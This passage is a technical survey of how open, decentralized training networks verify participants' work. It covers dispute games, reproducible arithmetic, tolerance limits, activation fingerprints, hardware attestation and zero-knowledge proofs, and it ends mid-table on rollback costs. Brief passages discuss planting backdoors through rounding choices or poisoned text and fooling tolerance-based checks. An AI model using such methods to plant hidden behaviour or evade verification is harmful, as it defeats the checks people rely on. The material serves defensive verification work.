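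4. They compare hashes for every operation in that step, such as a single matrix multiplication, and find the first operation where they disagree.
5. If the inputs match and only the outputs differ, the referee reruns that one operation and rejects the trainer who got it wrong.

The basic version of the game, bisection, compares the states at the midpoint of the disputed stretch and halves the stretch each round. It finds one bad step among a million in 20 rounds. Verde's trainers send more hashes at once, so they need fewer rounds. If they save 20 states at each level, they rerun less than 6% of the training during a dispute. With 100 states they rerun about 1%, but for a model with 8 billion weights the saved states take up several terabytes.

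A hash tree, or Merkle tree, stops trainers from changing their record of a training step during a dispute. A trainer hashes every operation in the step, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, the root, is left. Altering any operation would change the root, and the trainer commits to the root before anyone knows which operation will be disputed. For a step with 1,024 operations, ten further hashes are enough to prove later that a particular operation was in the tree.

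The referee needs only about a hundredth of the computing power required to run the model. The main overhead is that two trainers each do the whole job. The referee is sure to accept the correct result if at least one trainer is honest. If both are dishonest and submit the same false result, there is no dispute and the error goes unnoticed.

### Fixing the order of operations

Verde's game works only if honest trainers' results match bit for bit. Arun and colleagues therefore wrote RepOps, a software library that performs additions in the same order on every machine. When multiplying matrices, RepOps fixes the order in which the terms of each entry are summed, but still lets a GPU work on many entries at once, since they don't affect one another.

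This leaves part of the GPU unused. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, also at Gensyn, have since used a newer version of RepOps to train a whole language model (*OPEN-1B*, 2026). The table compares RepOps training times with those of PyTorch, the standard software.

| Model | Weights | Hardware | Training time relative to PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 66 million | one A100 | 4.1× |
| Llama 3.1 1B | about 1 billion | one A100 | 1.7× |
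| Llama 3.1 1B | about 1 billion | one T4 | 4.7× |
| Llama 3.1 8B (fine-tuning only) | 8 billion | one A100 | 2.3× |
| OPEN-1B | 1.6 billion | 48 H100s | 5.2× |

The first four rows come from the Verde paper, which compared RepOps with PyTorch at 32-bit precision. Companies mostly train at 16 bits or fewer, where GPUs have much faster circuits for multiplying matrices. The last row uses 16-bit PyTorch as its baseline, so it is a better guide to how much reproducibility would slow training in practice.

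The 5.2× figure excludes the time OPEN-1B's software spent hashing the model after every step. Hashing added about six seconds per step and made the run 6.7 times slower than PyTorch. Donaghy and colleagues expect to remove most of this delay by hashing on the GPU. They trained with 8-bit integers to save time, because the reproducible 16-bit version was 12 times slower than PyTorch on a single server. By the end of training, OPEN-1B's loss differed by about 0.2 from that of a 16-bit PyTorch run on the same data. For comparison, splitting a 2.4-billion-weight model among eight DiLoCo nodes raised the loss by 0.025.

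Anyone can replay a step of the 48-GPU run on one machine. The audit software processes each GPU's share of the batch in turn and adds the gradients in the same order as the cluster did. Based on the measured speed of a single server, one H100 would need about 15 minutes per step. The run had roughly 85,000 steps, so a complete audit would take one H100 more than two years. Gensyn hopes that many volunteers will each check a few steps.

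A matching step proves that the developers used the published text and recipe in that step. Donaghy and colleagues point out that the model may still have biases, since the published text may contain them. Auditors also have to rely on RepOps, which is proprietary, and a mistake in it could reappear in every audit.

Hawkeye, a system by Badash and colleagues, imitates a GPU's arithmetic on an ordinary processor without slowing the GPU down. It uses small test calculations to work out how the GPU orders and rounds its sums. It exactly reproduced multiplications of 4,096 × 4,096 matrices for three generations of Nvidia chips, which did not include the B200s used for Covenant-72B. Hawkeye could suit a referee who has to rerun one matrix multiplication and knows which GPU the trainer used. It does not make different GPUs produce identical results, and a training step contains many operations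 besides matrix multiplication.

### Rounding the differences away

Srivastava and colleagues let the GPUs add numbers in any order and then remove the resulting differences. The trainer calculates with 64-bit numbers and rounds to 32 bits after each layer of the model. The differences usually affect only the last few digits, so rounding normally erases them.

Rounding fails when a result lies almost exactly between two permitted values. If a network rounds to whole numbers, one GPU's 2.4999 becomes 2 and another's 2.5001 becomes 3. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded, and an auditor with a different GPU rounds the same way. When a result is very close to a permitted value, the trainer instead logs that the auditor should round to the nearest value. Otherwise, if the trainer got 1.9999 and rounded up to 2, an auditor who got 2.0001 would also round up and end at 3.

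With this method, three types of GPU produced identical weights when training an image classifier with 23 million parameters and GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times. The auditor used the log to correct about 20 to 25 of the hundreds of millions of values in each step.

The log is the main obstacle at larger sizes. Each GPT-2 step processed 512 tokens and produced a log of at least 18 megabytes. A Covenant-72B node processes about 393,000 tokens per step, so at the same rate per token its log would grow by 14 gigabytes per step, or more than 400 gigabytes per round. The actual log would be larger, because a model 600 times larger than GPT-2 would produce far more rounding decisions per token. The node would have to send the log only when somebody audited it, but would have to store it until then.

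A matching audit shows that the trainer followed the agreed procedure, apart from some freedom in rounding. A dishonest trainer could try different roundings of the few borderline values and keep the model it liked best. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this gives too little control to plant a chosen backdoor, though they leave a full analysis to later work. Arun and colleagues object that nothing guarantees that the differences between GPUs will always stay within the extra digits.

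### Accepting small differences

Yao's team built TAO, which uses a dispute game similar to Verde's. It accepts any result close enough to the checker's own, instead of trying to make machines produce identical results. The difficulty is setting limits on the difference that honest machines never exceed and that leave no room for an attack.

Yao and colleagues use two kinds of error limit for each operation. The theoretical limit comes from the rules of floating-point arithmetic. Each addition can introduce a relative error of at most about 6 × 10⁻⁸ at 32-bit precision, so a sum of 1,000 numbers has a known maximum error. Because real errors partly cancel, the team also calculates a tighter limit that treats them as random. The measured limit comes from running the model on four types of GPU and multiplying the differences between their results by three. For language models, the measured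 differences were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical limits.

To test the limits, the team tried to change a model's final answer by altering its intermediate results while keeping every operation within them. The table gives the highest success rate across targets of varying difficulty.

| Limit | BERT-large | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical, worst case | 58.6% | 12.6% |
| Theoretical, errors treated as random | 0% | 2.4% |
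| Measured, multiplied by three | 0% | 0% |

The measured limits also caused no false accusations in 1,000 honest runs, but using them requires more trust. When a result falls between the measured and theoretical limits, a committee reruns the disputed operation and votes, so most of its members must be honest.

TAO adds much less overhead for honest nodes than either of the other methods. It added 0.3% to the running time of Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. Finding the disputed operation took the challenger between 0.39 and 1.24 times the computation of one forward pass. If nobody disputes a result during the challenge window, the network accepts it without recomputation.

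An accepted result therefore either went unchallenged or differs from an honest calculation by no more than the limits. That seems good enough for a single answer from a finished model, which is all that Yao's team tested. They suggest extending the game to training by first finding the disputed step, but didn't test this. Training has tens of thousands of steps, and an attacker could push in the same direction at every one. Small permitted errors did not build up over the layers of a single forward pass, but this is weak evidence about whether they would build up over a whole training run.

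### Proof-of-learning and why it failed

Proof-of-learning, an earlier scheme that Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, shows how tolerances can go wrong in training. A trainer saves the weights at intervals and records the data used in between. A verifier reruns some of the intervals and accepts the proof if the recomputed weights are close enough to the saved ones. According to Arun and colleagues, the verifier chooses the intervals with the largest changes, assuming that honest training changes the weights only a little at a time. Someone who knows this rule can try to keep false changes small enough to avoid selection.

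Researchers soon found practical ways to forge these proofs. Srivastava and colleagues cite three such works from 2022 and 2023, including *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*. They attribute the weakness to the tolerance the verifier must allow for differences between GPUs. A pass shows only that the selected intervals look like training, not that the trainer did the work or used no other data. Proof-of-learning also needs a lot of storage. For GPT-2, saving the weights at every step would take 140 times as much space as the rounding log.

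*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that records a fingerprint of every update and reruns about 1% of steps, chosen at random, on the trainer's own machine. To make the fingerprint, it multiplies the weights by a fixed set of numbers after each step and hashes the much shorter result. Changing only a few weights would alter the fingerprint, so a cheat would have to change many weights in a coordinated way to preserve it.

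On two GPUs, this slowed training by a factor of at most 1.19 for models with up to 2 billion weights. The system almost always detected undeclared, missing or substituted training text when there was enough of it to affect the model. In further tests, Liu and Sharma tried to change the behaviour of a model with 100 million weights without disturbing the fingerprint, and the system detected every meaningful change.

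A valid record shows that the published weights came from the recorded run and that the run probably contained few false steps. A single false step could still go undetected, since 99% of steps are never rerun. The guarantee also depends on a program that runs on the trainer's own computer. Liu and Sharma scramble the program's code and assume that the trainer can't alter or imitate it, although a skilled attacker has unlimited time to try.

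### Fingerprints of generated text

Checking text that a model has already written is much easier than checking training. INTELLECT-2 had to check such text because strangers generated the answers for its reinforcement learning, and a dishonest worker might use a smaller or less precise model to save money.

INTELLECT-2 used TOPLOC, which Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) designed to tolerate differences between GPUs. Rounding affects small activations much more than large ones, so for every 32 tokens the worker takes only the 128 largest activations from the model's last layer. It encodes their positions and values as a polynomial that returns the right value for each position. The result takes up 258 bytes, about a thousandth of the space the full activations would need.

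In TOPLOC, the checker runs the finished text through the declared model and compares the activations with the stored ones. Each stored number has an exponent, which gives its rough size, and further digits, which make it precise. At 16-bit precision, the checker rejects the text if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the remaining digits differ too much on average. Honest results stay well below the exponent limit. In 2,000 runs of an 8-billion-weight Llama model, 99.5% of the exponents matched exactly.

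Generating text requires a separate pass through the model for each token, but a checker can process all the tokens together. Jaghouar and colleagues say that checking an answer can be up to 100 times faster than generating it.

In tests on three models with 8 to 10 billion weights, TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or precision and never rejected honest work, even when worker and checker used different GPUs. Badash and colleagues object that such methods have no formal guarantee and may fail against an attacker who exploits the differences they tolerate.

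Passing TOPLOC's check shows that someone ran the declared model, or something very close to it, over the text, but not that the model wrote it. A worker could generate an answer with a smaller model, then run the declared model over it once, as the checker does, to produce a valid fingerprint. INTELLECT-2's validators ran separate checks on how workers had chosen each token. TOPLOC also can't verify gradients, so it can't check the weight updates.

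### Hardware that vouches for its software

Trusted hardware could avoid repeating any work. Some processors, including Nvidia's H100, can run a program in a protected mode designed to stop even the machine's owner from reading or altering it. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. When a program starts, the chip hashes the software and signs the hash with this key. Other nodes can check the signature against the manufacturer's records, a process called attestation.

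In attestation, a valid signature shows that a genuine chip loaded a particular program in protected mode. Rounding differences don't matter because attestation doesn't compare results. But it doesn't show that the arithmetic was right, since a chip with a hidden defect can produce wrong numbers and still give a valid signature. Rerunning the work on another machine could reveal the error. The program also has to check its own training data, or the chip's owner could feed it different text.

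It is hard to say how much attestation would slow a large training run. Srivastava and colleagues and Yao and colleagues both mention a performance penalty, but neither paper gives a figure for training. The penalty should increase with how often chips exchange data, because a protected chip has to encrypt the data it sends. Tensor parallelism would then slow down most, and a node that synchronised with others only every 30 steps would lose little time on that exchange.

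Physical access is the larger problem. In 2025, security researchers published several attacks that used inexpensive equipment attached between a processor and its memory. Some recovered the secret keys that processors use for attestation. An attacker with such a key can sign false statements about software that never ran in protected mode, or that ran on a different machine. Manufacturers generally don't promise protection against someone who can open the computer.

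This risk is manageable in a guarded data centre, where the person renting a chip can't touch it, but in a permissionless network the participant being checked has physical access to the chip. Srivastava and colleagues warn that the guarantee fails completely if an attacker extracts the key from even one GPU. Unless the network limits how many nodes can be verified with one chip, a single stolen key could make any number of false nodes look genuine until the manufacturer revokes the key.

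## What zero-knowledge proofs can and cannot check

A cryptographic proof lets a node show that it did a calculation correctly, without anyone having to repeat the work or trust a chip's manufacturer. Checking the proof usually takes far less time than the calculation did. A zero-knowledge proof also hides the secret numbers used in the calculation. The main obstacle is the time needed to produce the proof. The fastest systems of late 2026 take roughly 40 to 100 times as long to prove a language model's output as to compute it. Existing proofs of training cover only small networks or small additions to large ones.

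### The parts of a proof

In a zero-knowledge proof, the prover tries to convince the verifier of a statement both can see, such as "the model with this fingerprint has a loss of 2.31 on this text". The prover also has secret inputs, called the witness, which here are the model's weights and all the intermediate numbers of the calculation. The verifier receives only the statement and the proof, which it accepts or rejects.

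The most important property is soundness, meaning that a cheating prover has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted. Assuming the cheat can't break the underlying cryptography, *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) puts this chance at about 2⁻¹²⁷ for its system, the same as guessing 127 coin tosses in a row correctly. A proof system should also be complete, meaning that an honest prover can always convince the verifier, and succinct, meaning that checking a proof takes much less work than doing the calculation.

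The zero-knowledge property matters less for training on an open network. It hides secret inputs from the verifier, but the prover is the node doing the training, which needs access to the weights and the text. In Covenant-72B, every participant already had a copy of the model. Such a network mainly needs proofs that are sound and take little compute to check.

The fingerprint in the statement is a commitment, which the prover publishes before the check begins. Like a hash, it ties the prover to one set of weights. It also lets the prover show later that a particular value follows from those weights, without sending all of them.

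### Turning a network into equations

Proof systems accept an equation only if both sides match exactly. GPUs train with floating-point numbers, whose sums can change with the order of addition, so developers first convert the model to whole numbers.

Suppose part of a layer multiplies the inputs 1.20 and 0.75 by the weights 0.52 and −0.31. Scaled up by 100, the calculation becomes

120 × 52 − 75 × 31 = 3,915

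Both factors were 100 times too large, so the result is 10,000 times too large and stands for 0.3915. To return to the original scale, the prover rounds down to 39 and proves two things:

3,915 = 100 × 39 + 15

15 lies between 0 and 99

Without the second condition, a cheat could write 3,915 = 100 × 20 + 1,915 and claim the answer was 20. A whole model becomes a very long list of such equations and range checks.

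The arithmetic also wraps round at a large prime number. This makes the random checks described below possible, but it can let false equations pass, because different numbers can look the same, as 14 and 2 do on a 12-hour clock. Many systems avoid this by using a prime of about 255 bits, far larger than any number in the model. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses a prime of only 31 bits, which processors handle much faster, so it must guarantee that neither side of any equation can reach the prime. Some sums inside a language model come to half the prime.

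Rounding a model to whole numbers changes its output. After Solberg converted a 32-billion-weight model this way, the model chose the same next token as the original in only 86% of positions on a standard text collection. Its perplexity was 8.3% higher, an increase of about 0.08 in loss. Two other converted models still scored within 1.7 points of their originals on an exam and a set of school mathematics problems.

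A company serving a finished model can avoid any mismatch by running the whole-number version for its customers too. The mismatch is harder to avoid in training. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) object in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that existing methods prove a rounded calculation, not the floating-point one the GPUs performed. A network could train in whole numbers from the start, as Gensyn partly did with OPEN-1B, but this would somewhat reduce the model's quality.

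### Why matrix products are cheap to prove

Most of a language model's arithmetic consists of matrix products, and one random number is enough to check a whole product. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) uses an identity to do this. For example, a prover might claim that multiplying the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the matrix with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8) gives a matrix with rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).

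The verifier picks a random number, say 10, and weights the four entries of the result by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000:

19 + 22 × 10 + 43 × 100 + 50 × 1,000 = 54,539

It then combines each column of the first matrix with the matching row of the second:

(1 + 3 × 100) × (5 + 6 × 10) + (2 + 4 × 100) × (7 + 8 × 10) = 54,539

The totals match, so the product is almost certainly right. If the prover had claimed 51 instead of 50, the first total would have been 55,539.

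The prover must commit to its result before it learns the random number. If it knew the number would be 10, it could raise the first entry by 10 and lower the second by 1, and the errors would cancel. In practice, the prover usually calculates the random number by hashing its own commitments, so it doesn't have to wait for a verifier to send one.

A false product passes only for certain random numbers, and there are always fewer of these than entries in the result. For a 4,096 × 4,096 result, there could be up to 16.8 million. The chance of drawing one is negligible with a 255-bit prime but could be almost 1% with a 31-bit prime, so Sable draws its random numbers from a much larger set.

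Multiplying a 2,048 × 4,096 matrix by a 4,096 × 4,096 one takes 34 billion multiplications, whereas checking the product this way takes about 34 million.

Even this check requires the full matrices, which are too large to send. Most provers for large language models therefore use sumcheck, a method for checking a sum of many terms. Suppose the prover claims that a million terms add up to c. It sends a short formula g, where g(0) is the sum of half the terms and g(1) is the sum of the rest. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = c, picks a random number r and asks the prover to justify g(r), which is a sum of half as many terms. After about 20 rounds, one value is left to check. If c was false, this last value is almost certainly false too.

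The prover then uses its commitment to show that the value is correct. In Liang's system, each layer's check ends with a claim about the layer's input, which is the previous layer's output, so the proof runs backwards from the last layer to the text. A pipeline worker could in principle prove only its own layers, provided its neighbours had committed to the same activations.

### Why softmax needs a table

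Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities by replacing each score x with eˣ and dividing each result by the total. Exponentials don't reduce to a few additions and multiplications, so provers look them up in a public table.

Wang's method first subtracts the highest score from all the others, so that none is above zero. Suppose one score is then −2. The prover rewrites e⁻² as a power of two, about 2⁻²·⁸⁸⁵, and splits it into 2⁻² × 2⁻⁰·⁸⁸⁵. The first factor is a division by four, and the second comes from the table, which can be short because it covers only fractions between 0 and 1. With 256 entries, the result is 0.1356, compared with a true value of 0.1353.

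The prover must also show that it really used the table. Suppose the table holds 3, 4 and 5, and the prover looked up 3 twice and 5 once. For a random number β, the verifier checks that

1/(β + 3) + 1/(β + 3) + 1/(β + 5) = 2/(β + 3) + 0/(β + 4) + 1/(β + 5)

The left side has one term per lookup, and the right side has one term per table entry, multiplied by the number of times the prover used that entry. If the prover had used a 7, no table entry could balance its term. Real tables pair each input with its output, so the same check also verifies the function's output.

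Lookups are slow to prove because softmax handles every pair of tokens. One of Liang's test models has 32 attention heads, which compare tokens in parallel, so a text of 512 tokens requires over 8 million exponentials per layer. Softmax took 56 to 64% of the proving time for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights. Multiplying by the main weight matrices took only 4 to 6 seconds of the total 41 to 59 seconds.

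### Three different claims

Descriptions of "verifiable AI" often blur three claims that require very different amounts of work.

| Claim | What the proof has to cover | Possible use in a training network |
|---|---|---|
| This output came from this model | Running the model on a given text | Answers that strangers generate for reinforcement learning |
| This model came from this training procedure | Every forward pass, backward pass and weight update, on stated data | A node's local steps |
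| This finished model scores this well | Running the model on test texts | A validator's scores |

The "PoT" in zkLLMPoT stands for "proof of training", but the system proves only the third claim and does not cover the training steps.

The next table gives measured proving times. Several come from a cost survey in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), and those for verifiable fine-tuning come from *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025). The speed given for FlashProve, a system Anthropic announced in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), comes from Solberg's paper. The systems differ in security level and precision, so only large differences between their times are informative.

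| Claim | System | Weights in the model | Hardware | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | zkLLM, 2024 | 13 billion | one A100 | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens |
| Output | Sable, November 2026 | 32 billion | one RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
| Output | FlashProve, November 2026 | 401 billion, of which 16 billion per token | one H100 | 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 texts |
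| Training | Kaizen, 2024 | 10 million | – | 882 seconds per step |
| Training, adapters only | Verifiable fine-tuning, October 2025 | – | two to four 80 GB GPUs | 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step |
| Training, adapters only | VeriLoRA, by mid-2026 | 3 to 13 billion | one A100 | 122 to 249 seconds per step |
| Score | zkLLMPoT, October 2026 | 1.1 to 1.5 billion | one A100 | 41 to 59 seconds for 512 tokens |
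| Score | zkLLMPoT, October 2026 | 13 billion | one A100 | 131 seconds for 512 tokens |

### Proving where an output came from

Proofs of a model's output have improved the most. *NanoZK* (2026) lists reported proving times for models the size of GPT-2, which fell from 67 minutes with one system to 22 seconds with a later one, both on 32-thread processors. Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per weight and token, partly because it ran on a newer GPU. At public rental prices, a proof for 4,096 tokens costs about 6 cents.

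FlashProve takes about as long as Sable per weight used, and unlike Sable it hides the weights. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that proving takes 70 to 95 times as much work as running the model. Solberg's figure for Sable is 41 to 50 times.

Some claims about very large models have much less evidence behind them. Wang converted DeepSeek-V3 into a form suitable for proofs, but measured only separate components on an input of 24 tokens. A single matrix product took 2.4 days to prove on a workstation, and one softmax took 11 hours.

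This kind of proof fits most naturally in INTELLECT-2's reinforcement learning, because the network's TOPLOC fingerprints couldn't show that the declared model had written an answer. Sable's proof covers where the answer stopped and how the model chose each token, using a random seed that the worker can't pick. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling.

Proving every answer would still take a lot of computation. Sable takes 398 seconds to prove a text of 16,384 tokens with a model of INTELLECT-2's size. If all 4,096 answers in a batch were that long, which is about half the maximum length allowed, the proofs would take one GPU 19 days. Finishing them within the 29 minutes the network needed to collect a batch would require about 940 dedicated GPUs. Proving only a random sample of answers would be feasible.

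### Proving how a model was trained

A proof of training has to cover the backward pass and the weight update as well as the forward pass. Kaizen, which Abbaszadeh and colleagues published in 2024, did this for VGG-11, a small image network. According to Liang and colleagues, each step took 882 seconds to prove, or about 15 minutes. At that speed, DeepSeek-V3's roughly 235,000 training steps would take more than six and a half years, and DeepSeek-V3 has 66,000 times as many weights as VGG-11.

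The 6.7 years is total machine time, which splitting the work across machines does not reduce. But once the trainer has committed to the weights before and after each step, different machines can prove different steps at once, so a thousand machines could finish in two and a half days.

Newer systems prove fine-tuning with adapters, in which the large model stays fixed and only a small set of added weights changes. Akgül and colleagues can prove a step in as little as 16.8 seconds. They combine the proofs for all steps into a single certificate of 4 to 6 megabytes, which takes less than 0.2 seconds to check. Their whole-number version raised perplexity by 2 to 3%. It is hard to judge how well the method would scale, because Xia and colleagues found no model size in the paper. VeriLoRA took two to four minutes to prove a step for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about a thousand times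 as long as the step itself.

Adapter training is easier to prove because the large model stays fixed, so the prover can commit to it once and reuse the commitment. In full training, every weight changes at every step, so the prover needs a new commitment each time. Liang's system takes about 124 to 142 seconds per billion weights to make a commitment. At that rate, one GPU would need two and a half to three hours to commit to Covenant-72B's weights, and would have to repeat this after each of the 30 local steps in a 20-minute round. Faster kinds of commitment exist, but the prover would still have to make a new one at every step.

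Xia and colleagues give several reasons why proving is slow. Many provers use numbers of about 256 bits, which a GPU has to handle in several pieces. These provers don't use the GPU's fast circuits for 8-bit and 16-bit matrix products. A proof must also account for every intermediate number. Proving one adapter step for a model with 7 billion weights uses 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, and it fits on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because the prover handles one layer at a time.

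### Proving a finished model's score

zkLLMPoT avoids most of this cost by ignoring how the weights came about. An audit works as follows:

1. The auditor chooses a measure, such as the loss on medical texts, and the range of values that would count as a pass.
2. The trainer commits to the finished weights.
3. Only then does the auditor reveal the test texts.
4. The trainer runs the model on them, reports the result and proves that it is correct.

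The order matters because a trainer who saw the texts first could tune the model to them. Keeping the choice of texts secret until step 3 isn't enough if the auditor uses a public benchmark, since the trainer may already have trained on it.

The work required is the same whether training took a hundred steps or a million. The times in the table are somewhat optimistic because Liang's team timed the main operations separately, on made-up numbers of the right size, and added up the results. They haven't shown a complete proof for a real model.

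A validator could use the same approach to prove its Gauntlet scores. Without a proof, other participants have to trust the scores or use their copy of the model to repeat the measurement. A proof would mainly help someone without the hardware to run the model, or a smart contract that pays participants according to their scores.

Proofs can also certify other properties of a finished model. Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026) proved in *Certified but Private* that small changes to a given input can't change a network's answer. For a network with 2.9 million weights, the proof took 5 minutes to produce and 10 seconds to check.

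### A rough estimate for Covenant-72B

No one has tried to prove a round of a run like Covenant-72B, but the published figures allow a rough estimate. A node's 30 local steps covered 11.8 million tokens, or 23,040 sequences of 512 tokens. If each sequence takes 131 seconds to prove, which is zkLLMPoT's figure for a model with 13 billion weights, proving only the forward pass would take one GPU 35 days, while the round itself took 20 minutes. To keep up, each node would need about 2,500 GPUs for proving, compared with the eight it used for training.

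This estimate is too low for zkLLMPoT, because Covenant-72B has more than five times as many weights, and longer sequences need more softmax lookups per token. But Sable is much faster. If its proving time grows in proportion to the number of weights, one GPU would need about five to seven days to prove the forward pass. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic, so if proving time grows in proportion to arithmetic, the whole round would take two to three weeks. A node would then need between 1,000 and 1,600 extra GPUs to keep up.

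The proofs would also be large. Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens takes up 135 mebibytes. At that size, proofs for 11.8 million tokens would take up about 400 gigabytes, even without covering the backward pass. That is about 200 times the size of the compressed update the node sends. Checking them would take a single processor core about 15 hours. Solberg plans to compress the proofs by proving that a verifier would accept them, but has built only the first part of that system.

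When proofs take this much computation, repeating the work is a better check for anyone who can do it, since that takes no more computation than the original calculation. But with a proof, one prover can convince any number of people, including those with no GPU.

### Proving only a sample

A network could also require proofs for only some of the work. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves a sample of a model's layers, and its experiments include one run on a Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights. As with any spot check, someone who tampers with a single layer may well go undetected.

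Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose using sampling to check a whole frontier training run. They cite an earlier estimate that proofs would make training about 500,000 times more expensive, and argue that their design could cut the added cost to the developer to a few per cent. During training, the developer would publish hashes of intermediate results from every layer. An auditor would later pick some steps, and the developer would rerun them and prove that the results matched the hashes. The proof would follow the GPU's floating-point arithmetic, so the model wouldn't have to be converted to whole numbers.

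The system doesn't exist yet, and a working prototype is expected to take about three years. Most of the estimated overhead comes from making the GPUs' results exactly repeatable, which slowed training by 1.6 to 8.2% in tests on eight H100s. The slowdown would be much larger for tensor parallelism with current software, because the repeatable settings reduce the bandwidth between chips by 64 to 89%.

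The design suits a large company better than an open network. Published hashes alone can't show that the training took place, because a developer could invent a consistent set for a run that never happened. The auditor would therefore record the traffic between servers, using either its own device on the cables or special network cards. On an open network, every participant would need such equipment. The proposal also leaves training across several data centres to a later extension.

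### What a valid proof leaves open

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whether a program ran correctly from whether its input was true and whether the program does what people wanted. A proof of computation shows only that the program ran correctly.

A proof can tie a training step to a particular collection of text, but it can't show that the text is accurate or harmless. If an attacker plants examples in the text that teach the model to misbehave when it sees a secret word, every node can train on them correctly and prove it. Proofs would, however, stop a pipeline worker from planting such behaviour by falsifying its activations, since any departure from the assigned calculation would fail verification.

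Correct work does not always improve the model. A step with too high a learning rate can make it worse, and so can an honest update calculated from old weights. Gauntlet scores only results, so it does not check whether the work was done correctly. A network would have to run both checks to guarantee both correct work and improvement.

A proof also cannot rule out cheating that the definition of the calculation allows. FlashProve, for example, accepts a reply that the provider has cut short, because the shortened text is still a valid output of the model. Sable closes this gap by including the rule for when a reply should end in the statement to be proved. In training, a node allowed to choose its own random seed or order of texts could run a step many times and submit the version that suits it best, with a valid proof. Akgül's team therefore makes the choice of training examples part of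 what the node has to prove.

Mistakes in the software can undermine a sound method. Anthropic's team used a computer proof checker to prove FlashProve's protocol sound, but only tested the programs that implement it. A missing range check, like the one in the rounding example, could let false results pass undetected.

Finally, a proof can't make a node respond. If a node does its training correctly and then goes offline, the verifier has nothing to reject, and the network can only set a deadline. With current provers, that deadline would have to allow for proofs that take far longer to generate than the training itself.

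## How long a submitted result stays open to rejection

Rerunning or proving a node's work can take minutes to weeks, and in the meantime the network has to decide whether to use the result. Blockchain payment systems face the same decision, and some allow about a week for objections. A training run that allowed a week would build hundreds of rounds on an update that might still turn out to be false.

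### Ledger, payment and weights

A contribution to an open training network leads to a ledger entry, a payment and a change to the model's weights, and these can become final at very different times.

**The ledger entry** is usually the quickest to become final. Covenant-72B ran on the Bittensor blockchain, which adds a block every 12 seconds, according to Bittensor's *The network*. The chain never reverts a finalised block, as Dwellir's *chain_subscribeFinalizedHeads* explains. Solana, which keeps the list of participants for Nous Research's Consilience run, switched to a new voting system in October 2026. This cut its time to finality from about 12.8 seconds to 150 milliseconds, according to RPC Fast's *Solana Alpenglow is live*. Arbitrum's *Finality* estimates that Ethereum takes 12 to 15 minutes.

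Payment can take longer. On Bittensor, validators submit scores for the participants, and the chain combines them at the end of each epoch, giving more influence to validators with larger stakes. The combined scores determine each participant's share of the reward. According to Bittensor, an epoch lasts about 72 minutes by default, which is as long as three to four training rounds of Covenant-72B.

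Systems that accept results unless somebody objects hold the money for much longer. Arbitrum and Base are rollups, networks that process transactions outside Ethereum and post the results to it. Users who withdraw money from Arbitrum's main network to Ethereum wait more than six days. Base's *Transaction Finality* puts the wait at five days, or one day if both trusted hardware and a zero-knowledge proof support the result.

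The weights are final when the network can no longer remove an update from the model. Covenant-72B's nodes applied the selected updates within about 70 seconds of finishing their local steps, and Lidin and colleagues describe no later stage for removing an update. The model therefore included a node's work before the node was paid.

### Why the usual window is about a week

A challenge window has to be long enough for someone to notice a false result and record an objection on the ledger. The *Stage 1 update* from L2BEAT, a site that assesses rollups, explains how the usual window came to be seven days. If most of Ethereum's validators conspired to block objections, users would need about six days to detect the attack, agree on a version of the chain without the attackers and switch to it. That leaves one day for the dispute itself.

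L2BEAT now accepts five days for rollups that do not yet claim to withstand a conspiracy of that size. Four days cover network failures, and the fifth gives an honest challenger time to outbid someone who bribes validators to ignore the objection. In a pessimistic model, a challenger would have to offer a fee of about $14 million to get an objection included within a day against an attacker willing to spend $100 billion. Arbitrum's main network has a window of 6 days and 8 hours because its developers assumed Ethereum's blocks came more slowly than they now do.

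A dispute can last longer than one challenge period. Arbitrum's *Overview of BoLD* describes a limit of two challenge periods plus two days in which a security council can step in, which is about 15 days in total at the current period length.

Repeating the calculation takes almost none of this time. A checker with comparable hardware could receive the data for one of Covenant-72B's rounds and rerun the round in about two hours. A training network could therefore stop accepting objections to its weights after a few hours, if it accepted the risk that an attacker might block objections for that long. It could still hold each node's stake for a week, so that a node caught cheating later could at least be punished.

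### Why training suffers more than payments

A successful challenge on Base invalidates the false claim but does not reverse the chain. Anyone whose withdrawal relied on that claim has to submit the withdrawal again with a valid one. No reversal is needed because nodes can calculate the correct balances from the recorded transactions, so a false claim does not change the balances they record.

In training, a false update enters every copy of the model, and nobody has calculated what the weights would have been without it. Every later round builds on the altered weights. Covenant-72B's rounds took about 21 minutes each, so a seven-day window for rejecting results would span about 480 rounds. That is roughly a tenth of the run, which had about 5,000 rounds judging by its token count.

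The only sure way to undo the damage from a false update is a rollback, in which the network returns to a checkpoint from before the update and repeats all the training since. The network can't just subtract the update later, because training will have already reacted to it. If the update raised one weight by 1.0 and honest training lowered it by 0.9 over the following week, subtracting 1.0 would leave the weight 0.9 too low. Other weights will have adjusted to the error too.

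### What rollbacks cost

Let λ be the rate at which challenges succeed, and D the delay between a false update and the successful challenge. Each success wipes out D days of training, so

share of progress lost = λ × D

| Delay before the challenge succeeds | One successful challenge a month | One a week |
|---|---|---|
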